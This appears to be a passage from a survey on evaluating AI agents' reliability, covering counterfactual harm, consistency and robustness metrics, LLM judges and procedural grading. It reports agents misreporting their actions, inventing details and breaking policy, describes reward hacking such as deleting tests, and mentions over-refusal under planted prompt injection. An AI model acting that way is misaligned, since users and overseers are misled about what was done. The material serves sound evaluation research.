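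Researchers can apply the Gumbel-max model to every token that a language model samples, then reuse the noise to see what the model would have written with a different prompt or weights. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that this preserves the choice of token when it should preserve the meaning of the action. In their example, an agent in a game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, it meets a lion and option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the token noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, even though its first choice was cautious.

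Their method labels each action with its meaning, such as cautious or brave. It infers the noise behind the label, predicts the label in the new situation, and samples an action that matches the predicted label. The method requires only samples from the model, not access to its internal probabilities.

They tested the method on 250 short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, after altering the model to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-level method. When another language model chose the labels, the figures were 12% and 38%. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B that changed one word of a prompt, the emotion of the text that followed changed in 5% of cases with their method and 37% with the token-level method.

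These results show that the method preserves what it was designed to preserve, but not that its counterfactuals are correct, because nobody knows what profession the altered model would have chosen. The models were also small, and the results on games were only illustrations.

In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) compared their predictions with true answers. In their setting, an operator asks an agent based on Llama 3 8B to configure a 5G base station, and the agent reports how the network performed. The operator then wants to know what the agent would have reported if the request had been different. The network was simulated, so the researchers could get the true answer by rerunning the simulation with the edited prompt and the same random seed.

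Their method reuses the agent's token noise, infers the hidden network conditions from the original measurements, and runs the edited request through a simpler simulator. They compared it with two kinds of rerun that used fresh randomness, on 100 of their 300 pairs of prompts:

| Method | Throughput error | Delay error | Report judged closest to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred conditions, simple simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
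| Fresh run of the full network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run of the simple simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

The judge was GPT-4. Inferring the original conditions helped more than using the more realistic network. However, the simple simulator had the same layout as the full one, so a real network might be harder to imitate.

Farzaneh and colleagues also generate several reports per question and use 150 solved examples to decide when to stop. This guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the set usually contains an acceptable report. But calibrating the stopping rule requires true counterfactuals for similar questions, which an operator of a real network would not have.

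### Counterfactual harm

Two actions can have the same regret even though only one makes some people worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it.

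They define the harm of an action as the average loss compared with a default action, counting only the cases that end up worse:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)]

The two utilities belong to the same case. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 has a harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An agent that wants to avoid harm can maximise

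expected utility − λ × harm

where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. With λ = 1, the treatments score 0.8 and 0.7. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages a customer's investment and could make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variable returns never chooses this trade, and may cancel the investment instead. One that penalises harm never reduces the expected return, because it doesn't count losses the customer would have suffered anyway as harm.

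Calculating harm requires a causal model, which trials can't supply. If a trial found only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, the harm of either treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The difference in harm between the treatments comes entirely from the description of how they work.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that a policy chosen to avoid such harm will generally lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment cures 82% of patients and kills 18%. Its harm is 0.09, so with λ = 1 it scores 0.73, which is lower than treatment 1's score. Choosing treatment 1 instead leads to two extra deaths per 100 patients, and nobody could ever identify the patients this choice protected. A defender can reply that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, so the disagreement is partly about ethics.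 But anyone who accepts that reply still has to base the trade-off on a quantity that no trial can measure.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem with a hypothetical example of three options for tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

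This objection applies to counting the people harmed, not to the penalised utility that Richens and colleagues propose. Their agent leaves its default only if expected utility rises, so a series of switches can't bring it back to where it started. Its choices still depend on what the evaluator treats as the default. For the customer-service agent, not escalating and always escalating are both plausible defaults, and the same decision can count as harmful under one but not the other.

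## Testing whether choices hold up when conditions change

With replays and causal models, an evaluator keeps the situation fixed and varies the action. The evaluator can also vary the situation and check whether the agent's choice changes.

A robustness test repeats a task under changed conditions, such as new wording or a faulty tool. To interpret the results, evaluators also need a consistency test, which repeats the task with nothing changed, so any differences between runs come from chance. If an agent's answers to the same request vary from run to run, they will also vary when the request is reworded, even if the wording has no effect.

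### Changes that should and should not matter

Suppose an agent has to book the cheaper of two flights, which cost $200 and $230. It should make the same choice if the customer words the request differently, the search tool lists the flights in another order, the tool times out once and then works, or the cheaper fare rises to $220. If that fare rises to $250, the agent should switch to the other flight, because keeping the old choice would cost an extra $20 (its regret). If the customer says the agent may no longer pay without asking, it should stop and ask.

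*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, describes two tests that compare outputs before and after the input is changed. The output should stay the same in an invariance test and change in a particular way in a directional expectation test. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer to each input, only how the two outputs should be related.

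A good evaluation includes both invariance tests and tests where the agent should change its choice. In the flight example, an agent that ignored prices and always booked the same airline would pass every invariance test, and one that switched flights after any edit would pass all the others.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) applies this principle to agents that query an unreliable source of information. In some runs the source never recovers, and in others it starts working after one to three useless results, so neither always giving up nor always persisting is right. In the study, agents rarely stopped querying a source after judging its results useless.

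### Consistency over repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: the agent behaves similarly when it repeats the same task;
- robustness: its performance holds up when wording, data formats or tools change;
- predictability: its confidence matches its results, which they measure with calibration and the Brier score;
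- safety: it rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does.

If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

For each task, the score is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed and half fail. Evaluators then average the scores over all tasks.

A related measure, pass^k, is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. Gupta (2026) explains in *ReliabilityBench* that this equals p^k if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p.

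| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance of eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | practically 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |

Outcome consistency gives the same score to an agent that nearly always fails as to one that nearly always succeeds. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, but evaluators have to calculate it for each task before averaging. An agent that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 90%, not the 43% they would get by raising its average success rate to the eighth power. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and one where every task has the same chance of success. The SWE-bench agent with an average score of 34.4% had an estimated 15.5% chance of five successes in a row, whereas an equal chance on every task would give only 0.5%.

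Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. Its average over tasks can't be lower than (2 × accuracy − 1)², so an agent with 16.7% accuracy must score at least 0.44, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. This effect seems to appear in the results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for Rabanser and colleagues' project. The least accurate of the 15 agents, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, and the least consistent agent is 50.3% accurate.

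Using few runs also inflates the score. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of 0, but three runs give it an average score of 0.33, because all three agree by chance a quarter of the time.

Two runs can end the same way after very different actions, so Rabanser and colleagues also compare trajectories. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs, and another counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose an agent looks up the order, reads the policy and issues a refund in one run, but reads the policy before looking up the order in another. The first measure is 1 because the actions are the same, and the second is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 because two of the three positions differ. The 15 models scored much higher on the first measure than on the second, so they chose similar actions but varied the order.

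Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents varied more in the arguments they gave tools than in their choice and order of tools. They scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for using the same arguments. This variation matters when, for example, an argument sets the amount of a refund.

### Robustness ratios and their flaw

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, and cap the result at 1:

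fault robustness = min(accuracy with tool faults / normal accuracy, 1)

environment robustness = min(accuracy with changed formats and interfaces / normal accuracy, 1)

prompt robustness = min(accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, 1)

The faults include timeouts and server errors. A typical format change turns "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". The rewording imitates casual messages with typos and abbreviations.

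A robustness ratio measures how much of its performance an agent keeps, not how good that performance is. If one agent's success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.72 when the wording changes, its robustness is 0.8. An agent that stays at 0.50 has a robustness of 1.0, but the first agent still solves more of the reworded tasks.

The dashboard has a real example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and a robustness of 0.98 for this model from 2024. The corresponding pages for newer models, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show much higher accuracy but slightly lower robustness:

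| Model | Accuracy | Fault | Environment | Prompt | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest robustness, but it solved 52.6% of the reworded tasks, more than twice Haiku's normal rate.

Haiku's ratios are also based on very few successes. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores match three runs of each of 26 tasks, or 78 runs. Haiku succeeded in 16 of them, and changing the formats reduced its successes by the equivalent of one. Its outcome consistency of 0.76 means it had mixed results on only seven tasks, so it must have failed at least 16 of the other 19 every time. GPT-5.5's consistency is only slightly higher, at 0.83, but it solved at least 18 tasks every time.

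The cap itself biases the ratio downward. If a change has no real effect, chance will sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it. The cap removes only the gains, so the average ratio falls below 1. Evaluators should therefore report both accuracies along with the ratio.

### Changed answers behind equal averages

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 80 with new wording. Its prompt robustness is 1, but the new wording may have made it fail 15 tasks it had solved and solve 15 it had failed. Users would then get different results on 30 of the tasks depending on how they phrased the request.

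Comparing the results task by task reveals these changes, but some of them will be noise. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two identical runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals (1 − outcome consistency)/2. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, 18% of results will differ even if the wording stays the same. Differences after rewording are evidence that the wording matters only if they exceed this rate.

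An agent's choice can also change without changing the pass-or-fail result. For example, the agent may ask the customer to confirm a refund under one wording but not another. Gupta's test would miss this, because it treats two runs as equivalent if they leave the database in an equivalent state.

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 19 science problems in several versions, including paraphrases and versions with the facts in a different order. They scored each answer by its similarity to a reference solution and counted a response as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B had the highest share of stable responses, at 79.6%, but three larger models had higher average scores. The highest-scoring model, Hermes-4-70B, was stable only 50.7% of the time. Text similarity is a crude measure of correctness, and one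 of the changes added contrasting scenarios, which did not strictly preserve the meaning.

### Findings on 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where, according to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability lagged partly because average robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, already ranges from 0.84 to 0.99 and has little room to rise.

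Most models performed well despite faults but differed in their sensitivity to wording. On the dashboard, 12 of the 15 agents have a fault robustness of at least 0.95, but only two reach that level for prompt robustness. Wording had a larger effect on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage on the airline tasks because few sequences of tool calls are valid, while in an open-ended web search it can send the agent in the wrong direction from the start.

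The fault test was milder than it sounds because the agent never sees most of the faults. The test injects faults into 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the same program then retries each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore sees only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls fail. An agent that makes ten calls has an 81% chance of seeing no injected fault.

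Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Weak models may also score as consistent because they fail the same tasks every time, as Haiku did. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by comparing consistency only on tasks that both the smaller and the larger model usually solve.

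*New Paper*, a post about an earlier version with 14 models, described the findings as tentative. The final version still uses only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. As of late November 2026, the dashboard had no results for models newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show whether the leading models of December 2026 are more reliable.

### Errors that raise no alarm

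Newer models still have trouble with false instructions and outdated policies, which, unlike a timeout, give the agent no sign that something is wrong.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work in banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work across software applications). They removed information, added irrelevant information or made some of it wrong. Each edit affected the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the description of the tools. Average scores fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, relative to the scores without edits. These are some of the results on APEX-Agents:

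| Model | Normal score | Score after edits | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |

Hunyuan and Qwen had the same normal score, but Qwen's loss was almost three times as large. The flaw of ratios also appears here, because Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss of all ten models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest, yet DeepSeek scored higher than Kimi after the edits.

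These edits call for different responses. An agent should ignore irrelevant information, check doubtful claims, and ask for missing facts. In one task about a company takeover, Xu and colleagues removed a valuation figure that the calculation needed. The correct answer stayed the same, but the agent had to ask for the figure first. The relative loss combines all these cases, so it doesn't show whether an agent was too easily distracted or too trusting.

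The failures suggest that at least one model relies too heavily on the information it is given. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an edited task after succeeding on the original. It rarely checked the altered information and often passed errors on. Among the edits to tool descriptions, rewriting a description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool, probably because the tool still ran without an error message.

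### Chess positions turned around

Chess allows exact invariance tests because some changes to the board provably don't change a position's value. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in a study also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate positions before and after such changes. One such change was a 180° rotation of a board without pawns, which moves each piece to the opposite square. Rotating a board with pawns could change the position's value, because pawns move in only one direction.

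All six models failed the rotation test. Each model's evaluations of the original and rotated positions were within 300 centipawns (roughly the value of a knight or bishop) of each other for at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. Many answers wrongly called the rotated position illegal, often because the model counted two kings on one side. The models declined to evaluate the rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. They did much better when positions were converted from standard chess notation to a description in words, giving consistent evaluations for 54.2% to 97.4% of pairs.

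In the rotation results, the average difference between a model's two evaluations can also mislead, because it leaves out failures. DeepSeek's lower average (997 centipawns, against 2,531 for GPT-5.1) is weak evidence that it is more stable. It covers only the 32 pairs for which DeepSeek gave two ordinary scores, while GPT-5.1's covers 366. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 14 of the 500 pairs and DeepSeek on 8.

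Hu and colleagues also tested changes that should alter the answer, using pairs of positions one move apart whose true evaluations differed by at least 80 centipawns. The size of the change in GPT-5.1's evaluations was off by 298 centipawns on average, the lowest error of the six models. This measure ignores direction, so a model that mistook a blunder for an equally large gain would get a perfect score.

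In another test, the models had to reject illegal chess positions, such as a board with two white kings. They did so between 44.2% and 96.0% of the time. A high rate is good evidence of understanding only if the model also accepts legal positions.

Five of the six models answered without extended reasoning, and all date from 2025. The rotated positions were unusual because the researchers made them by playing random moves and removing the pawns. Each model evaluated each position once, so the study can't separate the effect of a transformation from ordinary variation between runs.

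### Failing to change course

An agent can notice a change and still not act on it. *LiveGeo* (2026) tests agents on geographic tasks in a world that changes during the run. Agents gathered most of their information at the start and made few targeted checks later. In runs where the agent observed every necessary change, it reported the changes correctly but made the wrong final decision 36.4% of the time in one setting and 38.6% in another. An evaluator who only asked agents what had changed would have missed these failures, which resemble cases where an agent's actions don't match its stated confidence.

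Past experience can also make a change harder to handle. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) examines whether agents stop using a group of tools that has become unreliable. *Experience Rot* (2026) includes changes that produce no error, such as a setting that still accepts whole numbers from 1 to 4 but gives them new meanings. If 1 used to mean "most urgent" and now means "least urgent", an agent that relies on memory will send a valid request that has the opposite of the intended effect.

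The size of a change affects what these tests can measure. If a new price leaves the same flight cheapest, evaluators can't tell from the agent's choice whether it uses prices. They learn most from pairs of cases just on either side of the point where the best choice changes, but a wrong choice near that point is only slightly worse than the right one. Larger changes show whether the agent makes serious mistakes.

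### Worst cases and conditional value at risk

An average over many conditions can hide a few very bad ones. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after the edits, but a small number of very long runs caused the increase, and the median hardly changed.

One response is to report the worst result, such as the success rate with the least favourable wording, but this number is sensitive to noise. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success with each of ten wordings, and the evaluator runs each wording ten times. The lowest of the ten success rates will be 59% on average, even though the wording makes no difference. Testing more wordings lowers it further. As with estimates of the best action, the evaluator should pick the worst wording with one set of runs and measure it with another.

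Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is less extreme. It is the average loss in the worst share of cases:

CVaR at level α = average loss in the worst α of cases

Suppose two agents handle refunds. Agent A loses $20 in 10% of cases, and agent B loses $100 in 2% of cases. Neither loses anything in the rest, so both lose $2 per case on average.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
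| Average loss | $2 | $2 |
| Average of worst 10% | $20 | $20 |
| Average of worst 5% | $20 | $40 |
| Average of worst 1% | $20 | $100 |

In 100 typical cases, B's worst five are two losses of $100 and three cases with no loss, for an average loss of $40. The agents look identical at the 10% level and very different at the 1% level, so evaluators should choose the level before they see the results.

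Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures would obscure rare, serious failures. They report it separately as

safety = 1 − share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs on the airline tasks, which is only five runs. The average severity in those runs was 0.6 out of 1, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. Its worst 10% of runs are less reassuring, with an average severity of 0.064 × 0.6/0.1 = 0.38. Mild, medium and serious violations count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so an average of 0.6 means that at least one violation was serious. GPT-4o judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

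Rare losses take many test cases to detect. Agent B has a 13% chance of showing no losses in 100 cases, and it takes about 150 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend borrowing accelerated testing from engineering, in which testers create harsher conditions to make failures more frequent. This finds failures efficiently, but the evaluator then has to estimate how often those conditions occur in real use before calculating an average or a CVaR.

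### Natural and adversarial variation

Natural variation includes typos, timeouts and format changes that occur without anyone trying to make the agent fail. It can also include vague or self-contradictory users. To estimate performance under natural variation, an evaluator samples conditions roughly as often as they occur in use. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. If the model, prompt or tools change, the old evidence may no longer apply.

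Adversarial variation comes from someone who searches for a weakness. Suppose one wording in 1,000 makes a customer-service agent issue a refund it shouldn't. If ordinary customers use all wordings equally often, the agent makes this mistake in 0.1% of their requests. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. The failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so testers can't estimate it from a sample of ordinary requests.

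Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their framework, so an agent with a high robustness score might still obey a malicious instruction hidden on a web page. Agents that perform well on average can also be vulnerable to attack. Hu and colleagues cite research on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, in which opponents trained to exploit it won by luring it into serious blunders.

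## Checking how the agent reached its result

An agent can make the same choice however the request is worded and whichever tools fail, and still break the rules each time. For example, a customer-service agent might always issue the right refund but never verify the customer's identity. A grader that checks only the final database would give this agent full marks, so evaluators also have to grade the trajectory to catch the missing identity check.

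### Rules that allow several routes

Suppose a company refunds only orders less than 30 days old, and its agent needs a manager's approval for refunds above $100. A grader could check five things:

| Kind of check | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Required step | The agent verified the customer before changing anything |
| Forbidden action | It did not refund an order that was too old |
| Evidence | It looked up the order date instead of taking the customer's word |
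| Permission | It got a manager's approval before any refund above $100 |
| Honest report | It told the customer what it had actually done |

Under these rules, the agent can read the policy before or after looking up the order, so both routes pass. A grader that compared each run with a single reference solution would fail one of them. Evaluators can test their rules by collecting several valid solutions from different people or agents and checking that they all pass.

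The grader also has to judge whether the agent should have acted at all. These examples are based on the six control decisions that Mazaheri and Mazaheri define:

| Right decision | Situation | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The user asks the agent to archive a named email | Asking a needless question |
| Ask | Two meetings match the request | Guessing which one |
| Refuse | The user wants passwords taken from a shared drive | Treating it as an ordinary request |
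| Stop | The file already has the requested name | Carrying on working |
| Confirm | The user asks the agent to delete a billing profile | Deleting it without a final check |
| Recover | An earlier step failed | Continuing as if it had worked |

A test needs cases of every kind, including harmless tasks, because an agent that always refuses never does anything forbidden. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy on control decisions, at 95%. But it scored only 0.28 for usefulness when a tool's output contained a planted malicious instruction, because it refused too many harmless tasks.

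### Fixed checks and LLM judges

A fixed check is a program that examines the database, the files or the log of tool calls. It can verify that the agent checked the customer's identity before issuing a refund, and it gives the same answer every time. But it can't easily detect whether the agent misdescribed the refund policy in a message. To catch such errors, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades an agent's actions or answers.

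Judges do better when evaluators give them a list of possible answers, so high accuracy with a list doesn't show that they would have found the faults unaided. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight models to diagnose what went wrong, if anything, in 400 short synthetic trajectories. When the prompt listed nine possible labels, the models agreed with the reference labels 69–95% of the time. When the models had to describe the problem in their own words, agreement fell to 54–62%, a drop of 14.8–40.1 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from the program that translated the descriptions back into labels, which the researchers estimate was wrong for 3–5% of answers. A single model also produced the reference labels, and no human checked them.

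### Successes that broke procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents reach the right result in the wrong way. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench, and a GPT-5 judge answered six questions about each run:

- Did the agent's actions follow the company's policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did its claims about its actions match its tool calls?
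- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A run that passes the benchmark but gets at least one "no" is a corrupt success. If each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

gated success = benchmark success × product of the six answers

| Model | Tasks | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes |
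|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a lower gated success rate. Gating has an even larger effect on repeated runs. GPT-5 solved 58% of retail tasks in all four runs, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

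The models broke procedure in different ways. GPT-5 often told customers it would do something and then never made the tool call. Kimi mostly misstated or broke policy, while Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. In such cases, the database can be correct even though the customer was given false information.

The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. They reviewed only runs the judge had flagged, so this doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The standard is also strict, since an agent that passes each of the six checks 95% of the time, independently, would have a violation in 26% of its runs (1 − 0.95⁶). Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the gate treats all violations equally, so a misstated fee counts as much as an unauthorised refund. All three models date from 2025.

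Reading the runs also exposed three faults in τ-bench. Some task definitions leave out legitimate solutions. In some cases, a check written in ordinary language accepts an alternative solution, but the grader's database comparison rejects any change. The simulated customer sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent can't carry the action out. Some of these runs pass by accident.

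### Safety failures in everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges, in simulated workspaces full of files that may be outdated or contradictory. GPT-6.1 Sol judges the agent's work on 90 of the tasks against a list of correctness and safety criteria, and automated tests check the other ten.

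The first version of ShellBench, released in November 2026, covered 12 models. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness requirement, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety requirement, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). An expanded version in December covered 19 models and found 4,560 such failures in 40,871 correct runs (11.2%). The rate ranged from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest overall pass rate, yet its safety failure rate of 7.9% was lower than Claude Opus 5.5's 14.2%. Luna's few correct runs may have come from tasks where there was less to get wrong.

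The benchmark counts many kinds of failure as safety failures. On the freight task, 40% of attempts failed a criterion that forbids recommending a duplicate payment or an incorrect total. On another task, 76% failed because their plan did not properly cover a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail just by not mentioning the pickup. On a third task, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not reveal the entry in its reply. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm each failure would cause.

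The 11.2% is also uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. When human annotators checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. If the same share of all fails were wrong, the true rate would be nearer 6.6%. But the judged tasks have about four safety criteria each, and if the judge wrongly passed each criterion 3 times in 84, it would miss a failure in about 14% of runs. With so few verdicts checked, the true rate could be well below or well above 11.2%. EconoTimes also reports that when the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions several times, six received both a pass and a fail.

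### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A coding agent told to make failing tests pass might delete the tests, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, without fixing anything. This differs from breaking procedure while still doing the job, as when an agent books the right flight but misquotes the baggage rules.

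Evaluators can measure how often an agent cheats by running it in scenarios that give it a chance to do so. The rate depends on how tempting and easy cheating is in each scenario, so it doesn't show how often the agent cheats in ordinary use. An average can also hide different patterns. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has an average rate of 4%, and so does one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The developer of the first agent can look for whatever is unusual about that scenario, while the second agent's problem is more general.

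Fixed checks work well against known tricks. An evaluator can run the original tests from a copy the agent can't edit, and add hidden tests the agent has never seen. Someone still has to read trajectories, or have a judge read them, to find tricks nobody anticipated.

### Good results and due diligence

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores an agent's result and its process separately. An agent either schedules a meeting or buys a product for a user, and negotiates with another agent whose interests are opposed. Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent secures for its user. For a purchase, this is

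outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price paid) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

If the buyer would pay up to $100, the seller would accept $60, and they agree on $90, the score is 10/40 = 0.25.

Due diligence is the share of decision points at which the agent does what a simple "reasonable agent" program would have done. This reference policy gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only when better options have run out. The two scores, split at 0.5, give four categories:

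| | Low diligence | High diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor result | Negligent | Ineffective |

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They completed nearly all the tasks, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown almost nothing. In scheduling, the models were robust in more than half of the tasks, with GPT-4.1 at 63% and Gemini at 90%. In purchasing, the seller got nearly all the available value. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of the purchasing tasks, while the other three were ineffective in about 90%. Telling GPT-5.4 to consult every source and push for the best result raised its outcome score by 0.21 in scheduling but only 0.12 in purchasing.

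When an agent follows a diligent process but gets poor results, Microsoft attributes this to a lack of ability. The diligence score may instead leave out what matters most in a negotiation, such as how much to concede at each step. To help settle this, the reasonable-agent program could negotiate against the same seller. If it also ended up with almost nothing, matching its actions would be a poor measure of good bargaining.

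### Judges who know the result

People rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, and language models seem to have related biases. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which knowing the outcome affected models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than people's. A judge with this bias would overlook careless steps in an agent's successful runs and find fault with sensible ones in its failed runs. Process scores would then follow task reward, even though they are meant to measure something else.

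To hide the result from the judge, the evaluator should cut the trajectory just before each decision and show only what the agent had seen and the action it proposed. Removing the final score isn't enough, because later error messages also reveal how a decision turned out.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges in this position on 3,000 decisions from search, terminal and software tasks. Each judge labelled an action as critical to the task, a useful exploration, or unproductive. The score was macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives the three labels equal weight. The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 59.9%, and a model trained for the job scored 70.5%. However, the training labels came from a model that had seen the complete run, and the benchmark's labels come from a similar process. A judge could therefore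 lose points for calling a search sensible when it happened to find nothing. The trained judge's verdicts were still useful, because replacing the actions it labelled unproductive raised agents' average scores across six benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative method.

Hiding the result also removes evidence, since a crash may reveal a bug that the judge missed. An evaluator can have the judge grade each decision first without the result and then with it, and investigate any grades that change. To measure the bias directly, they can copy Baron and Hershey's design and attach a success to some copies of a trajectory and a failure to others. If the average grade is 0.80 with a success and 0.65 with a failure, the outcome alone accounts for the difference of 0.15.

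### Diligence for show

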